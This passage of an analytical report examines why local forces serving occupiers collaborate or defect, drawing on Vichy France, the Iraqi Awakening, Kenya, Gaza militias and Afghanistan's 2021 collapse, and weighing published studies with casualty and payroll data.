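The effect of this is easiest to see in Ferwerda and Miller's own data for municipalities within 10 kilometres of the line. The table gives the average number of sabotage attacks per municipality. Kocher and Monteiro calculated the averages for places with and without a double-track railway, and the number of municipalities and the bottom row follow from those averages by arithmetic.

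| Municipalities | German side | Vichy side |
|---|---|---|
| With a double-track railway | 2.81 (53 places) | 2.61 (18 places) |
| Without one | 0.12 (106 places) | 0.09 (131 places) |
| All | 1.02 (159 places) | 0.40 (149 places) |

The bottom row shows 0.62 fewer attacks per municipality under Vichy's rule, but most of that difference appears to come from the railways. A third of the places on the German side had a double-track railway, compared with 12% on the Vichy side. If a third of the Vichy places had also had one, and saboteurs had attacked places with and without one at the same rates as before, the Vichy average would have been 0.93 and the difference between the zones would have shrunk to 0.09.

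Armed attacks on Germans and their collaborators are closer to this report's subject than sabotage is. Kocher and Monteiro compared the zones in eight ways, each time separating places with a double-track railway from those without one. The German zone had more attacks in only two of these comparisons, and neither difference was statistically significant.

The dates of the attacks also make their locations weak evidence of who had governed the attackers. Germany occupied the south and then, in early 1943, abolished the demarcation line as a barrier. Only 32 of the 686 sabotage attacks with complete dates took place before the line was abolished, and more than half of all the recorded events came after the Allied landings of June 1944. By that time, resisters living on the Vichy side could cross the old line to blow up a railway on the other side.

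Ferwerda and Miller replied in 2015, and Kocher and Monteiro describe the reply in order to answer it. Ferwerda and Miller argued that chance local circumstances and later negotiations had also shaped the demarcation line, and that resistance groups had local roots and were still organised differently in the two zones. When they took account of all railway track, counting double track twice, they still found significantly more railway sabotage on the German side. They added that the Allies' plan for railway sabotage had few targets in the four departments.

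Kocher and Monteiro answered that a main line from Germany to the Atlantic was far more than twice as important as a branch line between two small towns. When Ferwerda and Miller looked at sabotage per kilometre of multiple-track railway, they too found no significant difference. Kocher and Monteiro also thought that Ferwerda and Miller had used the wrong list of targets, taken from a separate plan to wreck hoists and turntables in railway depots.

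Kocher and Monteiro make the stronger argument about the line. German generals drew it to keep particular railways, so it cannot be treated as random, especially since railways were what the Resistance most wanted to destroy. But they have not shown that Vichy's rule made no difference. The Vichy side had only 18 municipalities with a double-track railway within 10 kilometres, and the results vary so much that the data are compatible with a real difference of two attacks per municipality in either direction.

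The comparison would also be of little use for judging the role of the police even if the line had been random, because French policemen worked on both sides, under German supervision on one and mainly under Vichy on the other. Ferwerda and Miller were testing the effect of French political authority, and there was no version of the occupation without French police to use as a comparison.

### Why nationalists worked for Germany

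Many French nationalists supported Vichy, even though nationalism is commonly thought to make people resist foreign rule. Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018), in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, argue that nationalism can also lead to acquiescence or active collaboration, because political leaders connect it to their other goals. Vichy's leaders chose to work with Germany in 1940 although France could have fought on from its empire. They expected Germany to win the war. Many on the right also thought the French left was a greater danger to the nation than the Germans were, and collaboration gave them a chance to crush it.

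*Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*, a project summary by Monteiro and Kocher, reports a preliminary finding that fits this account. Using a card file of about 160,000 events that French historians had compiled, they found that the intensity of both German repression and French resistance depended on how common political extremists of the left and right were in each place. They connect this with an old idea among historians that much of the violence was a "Franco-French War", in which the right attacked the left under German protection and the left fought back.

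This is close to Ferwerda and Miller's view that exclusion from power led people to resist, even though the two teams disagree about the demarcation line. It also suggests why Germany found so many willing officials while remaining unpopular. A prefect could dislike the occupiers and still want their help against communists. Once Germany looked likely to lose, working with it became a poor way to win a French political quarrel, and the men with the fewest crimes to answer for could leave most easily.

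### The invasion and the Paris police

The Paris police changed sides only in August 1944, more than two months after the Allied landings in Normandy. On 13 August the Germans began disarming policemen in some suburbs. The three resistance groups in the force called a strike for 15 August, and most policemen stayed away from work. On 19 August about 2,000 of them took over police headquarters, and fighting spread through the city. Free French and American troops arrived in strength on 25 August, and the German commander surrendered that day.

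The Germans lost control of the streets because of the strike, and the policemen brought weapons and a fortified building to an uprising short of both. They also helped persuade the Allied command to enter Paris, which it had planned to bypass. But the German front in Normandy was already collapsing, and the police would have had little chance of holding their headquarters for long if no army had come. A much larger uprising began in Warsaw that month, but the Soviet army stopped short of the city centre, and the Germans forced the insurgents to surrender in early October.

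Allied armies therefore decided the outcome in France, and the police defected mostly because those armies were succeeding. The Resistance helped the Allies by attacking the railways. According to a French general quoted by Kocher and Monteiro, a shortage of locomotives left 200 trains standing in Charente and Vienne on 21 June 1944. Saboteurs could do this damage without winning over or killing any police. Police cooperation affected how many Jews and resisters the Germans caught between 1942 and 1944 more than it affected when the Germans left.

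As the Germans withdrew, resisters and crowds killed suspected collaborators without trial. HistoryNet cites the historian Ian Ousby's figure of around 10,000 deaths and adds that most of the victims belonged to the Milice. That claim is hard to accept without a count, because it would mean more than 5,000 dead miliciens, over a third of the organisation's peak active membership. Vandenhelsken confirms that the killers singled out miliciens, but notes that people came to use the word for any armed collaborator, which may have inflated the Milice's reported share of the dead.

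Most policemen kept their jobs, and the Paris force received the Legion of Honour for its part in the uprising. Of the two police chiefs, Darnand was shot by firing squad in October 1945. In 1949 the High Court sentenced Bousquet to five years of "national degradation", a loss of civic rights, but immediately lifted the sentence because he had helped the Resistance. Prosecutors charged him with crimes against humanity in 1991, but a gunman killed him in 1993, before his trial.

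## How did the Sons of Iraq turn on the insurgents, and how were they broken?

Many of the men who joined the Americans in Iraq in 2006 had recently been fighting them. The war was going badly for the United States, whereas the French policemen who changed sides in August 1944 had joined armies that were already winning. Insurgent attacks in September 2006 were among the heaviest since the invasion of 2003. The strongest insurgent group, al-Qaeda in Iraq, dominated much of Anbar, the Sunni province west of Baghdad. An American air strike had killed the group's Jordanian founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, in June. In October his successors joined with several smaller groups to proclaim the Islamic State of Iraq, which later became the Islamic State.

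### Why Sunni tribes changed sides

Al-Qaeda in Iraq treated tribal sheikhs as rivals. It meant to rule through its own appointed emirs, and it killed sheikhs who would not cooperate. *Nine Bullets for the Traitors, One for the Enemy* (Whiteside 2018), a paper for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, describes how the group killed an influential Ramadi sheikh, Khalid al-Ataymi, and left his head in the centre of the city. The group also competed with the tribes for money. Some Anbar tribes lived partly off the smuggling routes out of Iraq, and in April 2006 Zarqawi condemned them as "highway robbers" while his own men were taxing the same trade.

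For a while the killings kept the tribes down. Al-Qaeda in Iraq crushed an uprising by the Albu Mahal clan near the Syrian border in 2005, and then a second one in Ramadi. A third began on 14 September 2006, when a minor sheikh named Abdul Sattar Abu Risha announced the Awakening with a few other tribal leaders. Abu Risha had motives of both revenge and profit. Al-Qaeda in Iraq had killed his father, and even his partners admitted that he was a highway robber. American forces in Ramadi gave the new alliance money and military support, and by the following spring it had spread to Fallujah. Fighters from rival insurgent groups, which had been feuding with the Islamic State, also joined.

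Whiteside lists tribal power, money, revenge, exhaustion and politics among the causes, which are hard to rank. American wages probably mattered less at the start than later, because the national guard programme began nine months after Abu Risha's announcement. Zarqawi's policy of killing anyone who worked with the government seems to have backfired. Whiteside argues in his 2016 article that it pushed frightened tribes towards the American units that could protect them. The Islamic State kept killing Awakening leaders for years afterwards, and those killings served it much better.

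### The American guard programme

In June 2007 the American command began hiring former insurgents and their passive supporters as guards. *Sons of Iraq Program* (2011), an audit by the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR), describes how commanders contracted with sheikhs and other local leaders, who supplied men to guard checkpoints, buildings and neighbourhoods. The money came from a fund meant for small, urgent relief projects. Each guard had to pass a local check, pledge loyalty and enter a biometric database. Orders restricted the guards to their own areas and barred American troops from giving them weapons or ammunition.

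By the summer of 2008 there were almost 100,000 guards in nine provinces, about half of them in Baghdad. In one contract, 345 men cost $82,800 a month, or $240 each. The whole programme cost the United States about $370 million, or roughly $3,700 a guard, which is about 15 months' pay at that rate.

Commanders thought the guards were worth the money. In June 2007, guards in Diyala province, north-east of Baghdad, told American troops where to find 261 roadside bombs. The command argued that the vehicles saved from such bombs were worth more than the contracts cost. An officer in the Rashid area estimated that violence fell by 50 to 60% once the guards were in place. Others pointed out that insurgents could no longer recruit men who were on the American payroll.

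SIGIR did not dispute these examples but concluded that the programme's results were uncertain. The Americans had managed it as 779 separate projects, without an overall plan or any requirement to record what the guards achieved. Of the 98 project files the auditors examined, only one contained evidence that someone had checked whether the guards did their work. Violence was also falling for other reasons, including American reinforcements, 100,000 additional Iraqi troops and police, and a ceasefire by the Shia leader Moqtada al-Sadr.

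Controls on payment were just as loose. In 35 of the 98 projects, officers gave a leader the full estimated payroll every time, with no deduction for absent guards. When one brigade made its guards sign for their wages, only 454 of the 545 men on the register turned up, and the payroll fell by 17%. Several commanders said leaders kept part of their men's pay, and one thought some of it went to insurgents as protection money. A US Army captain pleaded guilty to stealing about $690,000, most of it meant for the guards.

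Some American officers paid Sons of Iraq leaders directly as a sign of trust. An auditor would call this weak control, but it may also have been part of the bargain, since a sheikh who could skim the payroll had something to lose if the contract ended. However, the Americans were paying groups to change sides as much as to staff checkpoints, and they could not tell from their files which groups had really changed sides.

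### The surge, the Awakening or both

Violence fell quickly in 2007. More than 1,700 Iraqi civilians died in May and about 500 in December, while American military deaths fell from 126 to 23 a month. President George W. Bush had announced the "surge" in January, which brought roughly 30,000 more troops and a new commander, David Petraeus. Petraeus moved soldiers out of large bases into small ones among the population, much as Galula had recommended. In the 2008 presidential election, John McCain's campaign credited the surge for the improvement, and Barack Obama's credited the Awakening.

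In *Testing the Surge* (2012), Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro compared four explanations for the fall in violence in Iraq in 2007: the surge alone, the Awakening alone, the two working only in combination, and sectarian killing having subsided because Sunnis and Shias no longer lived side by side. They worked out what should have happened in particular districts if each explanation were true, then compared that with what did happen.

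The researchers used 193,264 incidents that the American-led coalition recorded between February 2004 and December 2008, each with a date and place. They also interviewed 70 coalition officers, who together had served in 22 of the 25 districts that accounted for 90% of the incidents in 2006. Their data on civilian deaths came from Iraq Body Count, which compiles press, hospital and morgue reports. They did not run a regression, partly because nobody had systematic data on where Awakening forces were available.

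"Testing the Surge" concluded that the 2007 decline in violence in Iraq required both the surge and the Awakening. According to a Belfer Center policy brief based on the article, Sunnis who had changed sides told the Americans who the remaining insurgents were, where they were and how they operated, and American firepower protected these informants. Galula and Thompson relied on the same loop, in which control brings in information that helps extend control. The Awakening started it by supplying former insurgents as informants.

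The failed uprisings of 2005 and 2006 fit this account, as does a battle in mid-2007. The Islamic State had assembled a well-trained force outside Ramadi to retake the city from the Awakening's lightly armed men, but an American patrol ran into it by chance and stopped the attack after a fierce fight. However, the Awakening had started four months before Bush announced the surge, so these cases are better evidence that American protection was necessary than that 30,000 additional troops were. Biddle and colleagues reply that the great majority of Sons of Iraq joined after April 2007, when the surge was well under way.

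All 70 interviewees served with the coalition, and they may have noticed American contributions more readily than Iraqi ones. Minkov and Tikuisis also object, in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, that violence had generally peaked before the surge. If so, something else started the decline. Most of the fall in deaths would still need explaining, because civilians were dying in May 2007 at least as fast as in the summer of 2006. The combined explanation seems the best of the four for how fast deaths fell, but less secure about how the decline began.

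### Killing leaders and forgiving followers

The Islamic State did not know what to do about Sunnis who fought it. During 2006 it claimed no killings of Awakening members and called its victims in Ramadi "apostate policemen". In December its leader, Abu Umar al-Baghdadi, announced that about 70% of Sunni tribal chiefs had joined him, which Whiteside considers a bluff.

On 13 September 2007, the first day of Ramadan, the group killed Abu Risha. It announced that its men had planned the attack for a month with help from members of his own tribe, and that new "special security committees" would hunt down other sheikhs who worked with the enemy. A handbill later found south of Baghdad showed a photograph of Abu Risha posing with Bush, a drawing of a pistol and the caption "Was Bush able to protect him?"

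That same month Abu Umar publicly invited Awakening members to repent. Some on his own side disagreed. His chief judge, a Saudi named Abu Sulayman al-Utaybi, considered the tribesmen unpardonable criminals and admitted burning three Sunni men alive. The group had dismissed him in August. Its leaders repeated the invitation in 2008, 2009, 2011 and 2012. In 2011 a spokesman said the group killed only the Awakening's chiefs and those it had given up hope of converting.

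By 2009 the group also had an office for dealing with tribes. One of its envoys, Abu Khaldun, visited sheikhs south of Baghdad with gifts of robes and headdresses. He reported on who was friendly, who was stalling and who might sabotage the Awakening from inside. One sheikh pledged allegiance and told him three times that the group should "target quality not quantity". Another had rebuffed him and was standing for election on the prime minister's list, and Abu Khaldun asked his superiors for permission to move against him.

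In late 2009 an anonymous member set out the approach in a 55-page strategy document with the slogan "nine bullets for the apostate, one for the crusader". The apostates were Sunnis who had abandoned the fight against the Americans and the Iraqi government, and the crusaders were the Americans. The group already had similar priorities in Jurf ah Sakhr, a farming district south of Baghdad, where it attacked American forces only twice in four years, both times in early 2008.

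Sheikh Houssam al-Majmaai, the Diyala commander, was a target of both the attacks and the recruitment. In November 2009 gunmen fired on his car, the second attempt on his life within a month. Later a cousin in the Islamic State phoned him from jail and advised him to rejoin the insurgency. He refused, and called the approach part of an "ongoing seduction".

The group was not always this selective. Some of its attacks in late 2007 killed dozens of tribesmen at once.

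### Counting the dead

Whiteside used Iraq Body Count's records to count the Awakening members killed each year. The table gives his figures, with each year's deaths as a share of the movement's 90,000 members.

| Year | Recorded deaths | Share of 90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 149 | 0.2% |
| 2008 | 677 | 0.8% |
| 2009 | 254 | 0.3% |
| 2010 | 262 | 0.3% |
| 2011 | 204 | 0.2% |
| 2012 | 221 | 0.2% |
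| 2013 | 546 | 0.6% |
| Total | 2,313 | 2.6% |

These figures are certainly too low, because some killings never reach the press or a morgue. They also leave out people who were wounded or fled. But even if the true total were twice as high, about 95% of the members would have survived. Between 2009 and 2012 a member's yearly risk of being killed was around a third of the 0.8% that harkis faced in the last three years of the Algerian war. The harkis did not collapse until France had decided to leave. Many Awakening members had moved into government jobs by the end of 2010, but even counting only the 54,000 or so who had not, the risk was below 0.5% a year.

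Some places were much more dangerous than the national average. Jurf ah Sakhr had about 200 Awakening guards in 2008, and Iraq Body Count recorded 17 Awakening deaths there in 2009, 14 in 2010 and 13 in 2011. If the detachment stayed the same size, its members faced a 6 to 9% risk of death each year, and most would have known several of the victims.

Elsewhere the killings were too few to have broken the movement by numbers alone, so much of their effect must have come from the choice of victims and the offer of a way out. Whiteside compared the recorded deaths with the Islamic State's own monthly lists of its operations in four places.

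| Place | Deaths recorded, 2007–13 | Deaths the group claimed | Attacks it claimed | Attacks on leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurf ah Sakhr | 55 | 46 | 58 | 23 |
| Garma, near Fallujah | 44 | 46 | 25 | 9 |
| Baqubah, capital of Diyala | 312 | 153 | 152 | 73 |
| Mosul | 4 | 7 | 15 | 7 |

In the first three places, 45% of the claimed attacks were on leaders or important sheikhs. Half of those in Jurf ah Sakhr were close-range killings in the middle of the night. The Americans had often hired and paid whole groups of guards through one man, so killing or frightening him could leave the rest without a contract or a protector. Whiteside thinks the insurgents spared the men at the checkpoints because they hoped to recruit them later.

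The Islamic State's amnesty made leaving safer by promising that nobody would harm a guard who repented. An Irish constable who resigned in 1920, by contrast, had poor prospects and hostile neighbours. In the inequality for a recruit's decision, the amnesty lowers W, the advantage of serving over his next best option, while the killings raise q. The two measures work better together because a guard has the most reason to quit when staying is dangerous and leaving is safe.

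There is much less evidence for the amnesty's effect than for the killings. Abu Khaldun's letters show that the group made the offers and that some sheikhs listened, but there is no count of the guards who accepted. In 2010 a member of the group told the *New York Times* that the number was rising every day, but he had an interest in people believing that. American officers had anecdotal reports of small numbers of guards joining the insurgents, and the guards' leaders denied the reports.

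### Broken promises in Baghdad

Many people blame the Iraqi government instead. Its prime minister, Nuri al-Maliki, led a mostly Shia coalition that had little reason to trust armed Sunnis, some of whom had been killing government soldiers a year or two earlier. The government took over the guards in stages between October 2008 and April 2009, and promised jobs to 95,120 of them. By December 2010 it had provided 39,224, almost all in Baghdad, and had offered none since November 2009. It stopped hiring so that the guards could protect the March 2010 election, then spent months trying to form a cabinet.

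Some of the jobs were for cleaners or drivers, and one official heard that the men disliked "pushing brooms". SIGIR calculated that provinces had paid wages on time only 42% of the time, and in June 2010 guards reportedly walked away from checkpoints in Anbar and Kirkuk because they had not been paid. The government also arrested some Awakening members on suspicion of helping insurgents, sometimes rightly and sometimes by mistake.

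In the harshest version of this account, Maliki's government had Awakening members killed or let Shia militias kill them. Stuart Bowen, who had led SIGIR, made such a claim in 2015. Whiteside's comparison of the killings the Islamic State claimed with those Iraq Body Count recorded is good evidence against it. In Jurf ah Sakhr and Garma, the two totals were about the same. In Baqubah, the Islamic State claimed only half as many deaths as were recorded, but 32 months of its lists are missing. For 2011 and 2012, for which Whiteside had all the lists, it claimed 68 deaths, compared with 95 recorded.

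The group's claims match Iraq Body Count's records less closely than the totals suggest. In Garma, the group claimed 25 deaths in 2008, when Iraq Body Count recorded four, and 11 in 2013, when it recorded 31. These two differences nearly cancel out. Shia militias may also have killed some of the Awakening's members in Baqubah. Still, the group claimed too many of these deaths for the government to have been the main killer, unless the group was taking credit for a very large number of murders committed by others.

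A milder version of the rival account is that late pay and missing jobs drove the surviving members away, whoever killed the others. The timing gives this some support. Baqubah's Awakening was falling apart by October 2010, but only 23 deaths were recorded there that year, compared with 95 in 2008. If killings had been the only cause, it would probably have collapsed earlier.

A comparison between places favours Whiteside's account. The table combines his figures with SIGIR's records of jobs and pay, which cover each place's whole province up to December 2010.

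| Place and province | Awakening fell apart | Deaths recorded before that year | Per 10,000 inhabitants | Guards given government jobs | Wages on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baqubah, Diyala | 2010 | 141 | 6.4 | 5% | 38% |
| Jurf ah Sakhr, Babil | 2011 | 37 | 4.6 | 0% | 39% |
| Garma, Anbar | 2013 | 13 | 1.1 | 0% | 32% |

The Iraqi government treated the guards badly in all three provinces, and if anything worst in Anbar. Yet the Awakening lasted longest in Anbar's Garma, which had the fewest killings for its size, and some Anbar tribes around Ramadi held out even after Garma fell. This mistreatment therefore cannot explain why the Awakening collapsed three years earlier in one place than in another.

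The comparison covers only three places, though, and its population figures are rough. The Islamic State may have killed more people in Baqubah because it was already stronger there, in which case its strength could also explain the collapse. We also can't tell from it whether killings would have broken guards who had steady wages and secure jobs, because none of these provinces provided them.

The effect of the American departure is harder to isolate. The last troops left in December 2011, but recorded deaths barely changed in 2012 and more than doubled only in 2013. By then the Awakening had already failed in Baqubah and Jurf ah Sakhr. The withdrawal may still have contributed, because the United States had agreed in 2008 to leave by the end of 2011, which gave guards three years to think about what would happen to them afterwards. They had also already exchanged an American patron for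 a government that many of them had fought.

Sabah al-Azab al-Janabi, who led the Awakening in Jurf ah Sakhr and became mayor, survived an assassination attempt in 2009 and was badly wounded by a bomb in 2010. By the end of 2011 he had fled Iraq, partly because of the Islamic State and partly because the government's forces no longer trusted him. The Islamic State then turned to attacking those forces. The number of people it claimed to have killed outside the Awakening rose from 10 in 2011 to 40 in 2012 and 55 in 2013.

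Whiteside attributes the rise to the loss of guards who could tell the army what was happening locally. This is plausible, but the Americans left the district at the same time. He also points to Mosul, which never had an Awakening, where the group claimed 73 attacks in one month in late 2011, compared with 52 in Anbar and only 20 in Diyala. But Diyala's Awakening was already in trouble by then, so weaker local guards did not always mean more attacks.

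His 2018 paper puts more of the blame on the government than his earlier article did. It accepts that Maliki's harassment of Sunni politicians and his suppression of protests in Anbar in 2012 and 2013 helped the Islamic State present itself as the Sunnis' only protector. Combining the two explanations seems closer to the truth than relying on either alone. The killings best explain where the Awakening broke first, while unpaid wages and the loss of American support help to explain why so few deaths were enough to break it. A better test would need records of when individual guards quit and whether they had been paid, but SIGIR found that even attendance lists were missing from most of the files.

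## When does attacking an occupier's local forces succeed?

The Islamic State broke most of the Awakening while killing fewer than 1% of its members in any year. In Kenya in 1953, insurgents killed dozens of people in one night because of their ties to a colonial militia, but the militia grew. A militiaman under attack can quit, fight harder, or ask his patron for more protection. His choice depends on whether the insurgents would let him go home, whether the patron can keep him alive, and whether he expects the patron to stay.

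### A way back

The inequality for a recruit's decision left out the danger of quitting. Let d be the chance that insurgents kill a man for his past service even though he has resigned, and let W cover only pay and the other benefits of serving. He should then stay if

W > (q + r × s − d) × L

With the values used earlier, q + r × s is 6.75%. If the insurgents honour an amnesty, d is zero and he should stay only if W is more than 6.75% of L. If they kill one in ten of the men who resign, the bracket falls to −3.25%, and he should stay even without pay. Doubling the killings of serving men would raise the bracket only to −2.5%. Violence therefore drives men out only if serving is clearly more dangerous than quitting.

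Kalyvas and the political scientist Paul Staniland have both studied how insurgents drive their own people to side with the government. Kalyvas uses the term "ethnic defection" for people joining an organisation opposed to their ethnic group's national aspirations and ending up fighting other members of the group. In a 2008 article, he argued that it depends largely on how much territory the government controls and how much violence the insurgents have already used. Relatives of the insurgents' victims want revenge, but they can act on it only where the government is strong enough to arm and shelter them.

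Staniland studied fighting between rebel groups that claim to represent the same community. The losers may turn to the government because they have nowhere else to go, a process he calls "fratricidal flipping". In Sri Lanka, the Tamil Tigers all but destroyed a rival Tamil group in 1986 and then attacked others, and some of the survivors later fought on the government's side. Staniland thinks government policy seldom triggers such defections, although the government has to protect the defectors. Voller reports in *Militias as a tool for Encouraging Ethnic Defection* that Staniland also argues a truly shattered faction has too few men and weapons to be worth hiring.

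Voller uses archives from Iraq's war against Kurdish separatists and Sudan's first civil war to argue that governments also raise militias to cause defections, and ideally to make them irreversible. Such a government is trying to raise d in the inequality. French soldiers in Algeria did this when they drove a man through his village in a military vehicle.

Kenya is a well-known example of insurgents harming their own cause. Mau Mau was an uprising against British rule, mainly among the Kikuyu, and the British raised a Home Guard from the same people. On the night of 26 March 1953, Mau Mau fighters attacked the settlement of Lari while many of its guards were out on patrol. They burned families in their huts and killed a former chief whom many blamed for a land settlement that had cost others their farms. The official count was 74 dead. Home guards, police and soldiers then took revenge on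 suspected Mau Mau supporters and killed about 150 people, again by the official count.

The killings at Lari turned many Kikuyu against Mau Mau, and by 1954 the Home Guard had about 25,000 men. The attackers had shown that they would also target a guard's wife and children, who might not be safe even if he resigned. The British could use a truthful account of the massacre to recruit.

But the historian Daniel Branch, who has written the fullest study of these loyalists, doesn't think the Lari massacre decided which side Kikuyu took. He argues that many stayed on good terms with both sides well into the war, and that loyalism spread as the British began winning and rewarding it. In 1954 and 1955 the British also forced about a million people into guarded villages, where it was much harder to stay neutral. Kenya therefore fits both halves of Kalyvas's argument, and nobody knows how large the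 Home Guard would have become if the British had been losing after the massacre.

France in 1944 is a closer comparison because two local forces faced the same resistance at the same time. The Resistance courted policemen but treated membership of the Milice as an offence in itself. The Paris police changed sides, while many miliciens retreated into Germany with the occupier, partly because they had been more committed to Germany's cause to begin with.

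### Protection in Gaza

Israel's recruits in Gaza live behind a line that Hamas, the Islamist movement that took over the territory in 2007, can rarely cross. Reuters' *Israel-backed militia kill two Hamas operatives in Gaza, militia says* reported in January 2026 that Israel held well over half of Gaza under a ceasefire reached in October 2025, but that nearly all of the two million inhabitants lived in the part Hamas held.

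In *Israel’s Gaza militia experiment nears its end*, Milshtein (2026), a former head of the Palestinian affairs section of Israeli military intelligence, counts five main armed groups in the Israeli-held areas, with several thousand members at most. The largest, the Popular Forces, is made up mostly of members of a Bedouin clan and began operating in southern Gaza around May 2024, according to Arab News' *What do we know about the Israeli-backed Palestinian militias* (2026). The group denies receiving Israeli support, but Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged in June 2025 that Israel was backing anti-Hamas clans. *‘We Can’t Hide’* (2026) quotes his reason: "It saves the lives of IDF soldiers."

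Israel had drones over Gaza and could kill individual commanders from the air, yet it still recruited people on the ground for work that drones could not do. Ynet's *Israel cooperates with Gaza militias against Hamas during ceasefire*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, explains that the ceasefire kept Israeli soldiers behind a line that militiamen could still cross. Israel also used members of the Popular Forces to lure Hamas fighters out of tunnels in Rafah.

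Israel also kept looking for informers. On 22 November 2026 Hamas's armed wing shot one of its own members in Khan Younis for spying. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حماس» تعدم عنصراً من «القسام» بعدما أدانته بـ«التخابر»* quotes sources in the Palestinian factions who say he had told Israel about a field commander. They say the strike on that commander also killed the new head of the Khan Younis brigade, who Israel had not known was there. If this is true, an informer led Israel to a senior commander whom its surveillance had missed. But the account rests on a confession that Hamas says the prisoner made, and no outsider has checked it. The number of people shot that morning is also disputed, since JNS's *Gaza’s reign of terror* reports several executions.

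Israel protects the armed groups more closely than France protected the harkis. It gives them intelligence, weapons and food, and has flown wounded fighters to Israeli hospitals. A former operations officer of the army's Gaza Division told the Wall Street Journal that "we intervene actively" when Hamas fighters approach them. So a militiaman's present risk, q, is probably low while he stays behind the line, although there is no reliable count of deaths.

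The protection did not save Yasser Abu Shabab, the founder of the Popular Forces, who died on 4 December 2025. His group said that someone involved in a violent quarrel between families had shot him and that Hamas played no part. Milshtein calls his death an assassination within the militia. The group survived under his deputy, Ghassan Duhine, and within five weeks it claimed to have killed two Hamas members in a raid. It and other groups also reported gaining recruits since the ceasefire, but they have an obvious interest in saying so.

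Hamas has used much the same mixture of threats and pardons as the Islamic State did in Iraq. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *محاولات تفكيك المليشيات في غزة... جهد عشائري وأمني مكثف* describes repeated offers of repentance after the ceasefire, with clan elders as go-betweens and pardons mainly for men who had not killed anyone. An official in Gaza's interior ministry told Felesteen Online's *مصدر أمني لـ"فلسطين أون لاين": لا تراجع عن استئصال مخططات ضرب الجبهة* that dozens had surrendered. Even if that is true, it is a small share of the several thousand militiamen. A man who has killed generally gets no such offer, so his d remains high and he has good reason to stay in the militia.

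Hamas also tries to make recruits doubt Israel. In one statement, it warned informers that the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, would deceive them until they reached "a point of no return" (Israel National News, *Hamas issues ultimatum to collaborators*).

Local forces who live in guarded enclaves, away from nearly everyone else, are better protected but lose touch with the people they are supposed to know, as the Irish police did. On 24 September 2026, masked Palestinian gunmen raided a building in Jabaliya where displaced families were sleeping. Youssef Al-Sheikh, one of the men they beat, recalled that they accused a relative of belonging to the resistance because they had found a black T-shirt among his things. They photographed three men, sent the pictures to somebody by phone, and released the men after a call. It is unclear which group carried out the raid, but gunmen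 who have to send photographs away to identify their captives are not supplying much local knowledge.

The bigger threat to the groups is an Israeli withdrawal. On 31 July 2026 the Board of Peace, which President Donald Trump set up to oversee the ceasefire, published a plan that calls for Hamas and the other militias to disarm while Israel withdraws in stages (Eichner, 2026, *Trump proposes Gaza roadmap*). Hamas also secured a clause barring members of the Israeli-backed groups from Gaza's future security forces. In August, Hamas called on Gazans to kill the groups' leaders, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hamas calls on Gazans to assassinate key figures in Israeli-backed militias*.

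Israeli security officials assumed that the militiamen could not stay where they were after a withdrawal. Arab 48's *زيني يحذر من "7 أكتوبر سياسي" وسط رفض لخريطة المرحلة الثانية* (2026) cites an Israeli broadcaster's report that the officials proposed moving them to "New Rafah", a city that the United Arab Emirates would build and international troops would guard. A Gaza resident quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli-backed militias in Gaza believe Hamas will not disarm* said that if the groups were dismantled, people would think twice about working with Israel "for fear of being abandoned".

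By late November 2026 Israel had not withdrawn, and the anti-Hamas armed groups were still there. Israel had officially rejected the plan, but its security cabinet then agreed to admit international peacekeepers. The Times of Israel's *Board of Peace hails Gaza ‘turning point’* describes Hamas as still armed, refilling its ranks and in no hurry to give up its weapons. *New anti-Hamas militia apparently established in central Gaza* (Yohanan 2026) reports that on 29 November a man announced another anti-Hamas group in a video, apparently from inside Hamas's territory. So the groups had survived more than a year of threats and pardons, but they had not had to do so without the Israeli army.

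Milshtein expects them to end like the South Lebanon Army, a militia that Israel backed for more than two decades. After Israel announced that it would leave southern Lebanon by July 2000, the militia collapsed over a few days that May, and thousands of its members and their relatives fled to Israel.

### Afghanistan in 2021

Afghanistan's army and police collapsed on a much larger scale. As the forces of a recognised government, they were not auxiliaries in this report's sense, but they relied on the United States for money, air support and maintenance.

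The Afghan security forces had withstood far heavier losses than the harkis. President Ashraf Ghani said in January 2019 that more than 45,000 of their members had died since he took office in September 2014. That is about 10,000 a year from a force of roughly 300,000, or around 3.5%. The true rate may have been higher, because the payrolls included many soldiers who did not exist. Recruits kept coming anyway, many because they needed the wages.

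In an agreement signed in Doha on 29 February 2020, the United States promised the Taliban that it would withdraw all its troops from Afghanistan within 14 months. In return, the Taliban promised not to attack American forces and to stop terrorist groups from using Afghanistan against the United States and its allies. The Afghan government was not a party to the deal, and the Taliban did not promise to stop attacking its soldiers. In April 2021 President Joe Biden confirmed that the troops would leave, though a few months later than agreed.

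The US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) investigated the collapse and concluded in its first findings, published in 2022, that the most important single cause was the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors. Part of the damage was the loss of air support. American air strikes fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, and almost half of the 2020 strikes took place in the two months before the agreement. The Afghan air force could not replace them for long because the foreign contractors who maintained its aircraft were also leaving.

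Afghan forces also collapsed because many soldiers and officials believed the Doha agreement meant that the Americans were handing the country to the Taliban. Taliban commanders encouraged this belief and often sent village elders to isolated posts to offer safe passage home, and sometimes a little money, to men who handed over their weapons. Such deals began in the countryside in 2020 and spread the next year to district centres and then to provincial capitals. The first provincial capital fell on 6 August 2021, and the Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August.

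Each deal made the next one more likely, because the soldiers in a post whose neighbours had gone home could expect no help from them and had just seen that surrender was possible. The offer was less safe than it looked, but d only has to look low when a soldier is deciding whether to surrender. Human Rights Watch later documented the killing or disappearance of more than 100 former members of the security forces in four provinces.

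The Doha agreement did not bring down a healthy force. SIGAR listed five other causes:

- The United States had changed how much support it gave.
- The Afghan forces had never become able to sustain themselves.
- Ghani kept replacing commanders and promoted loyalists.
- His government had no workable national security plan.
- The Taliban exploited these weaknesses well.

An army with honest payrolls and its own mechanics might have survived the American departure, or at least lasted longer. But the forces had lacked both for years and had still kept fighting until the Americans were nearly gone. These weaknesses help explain why the collapse was so complete, but not why it happened that summer.

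### Why patrons cannot easily promise to stay

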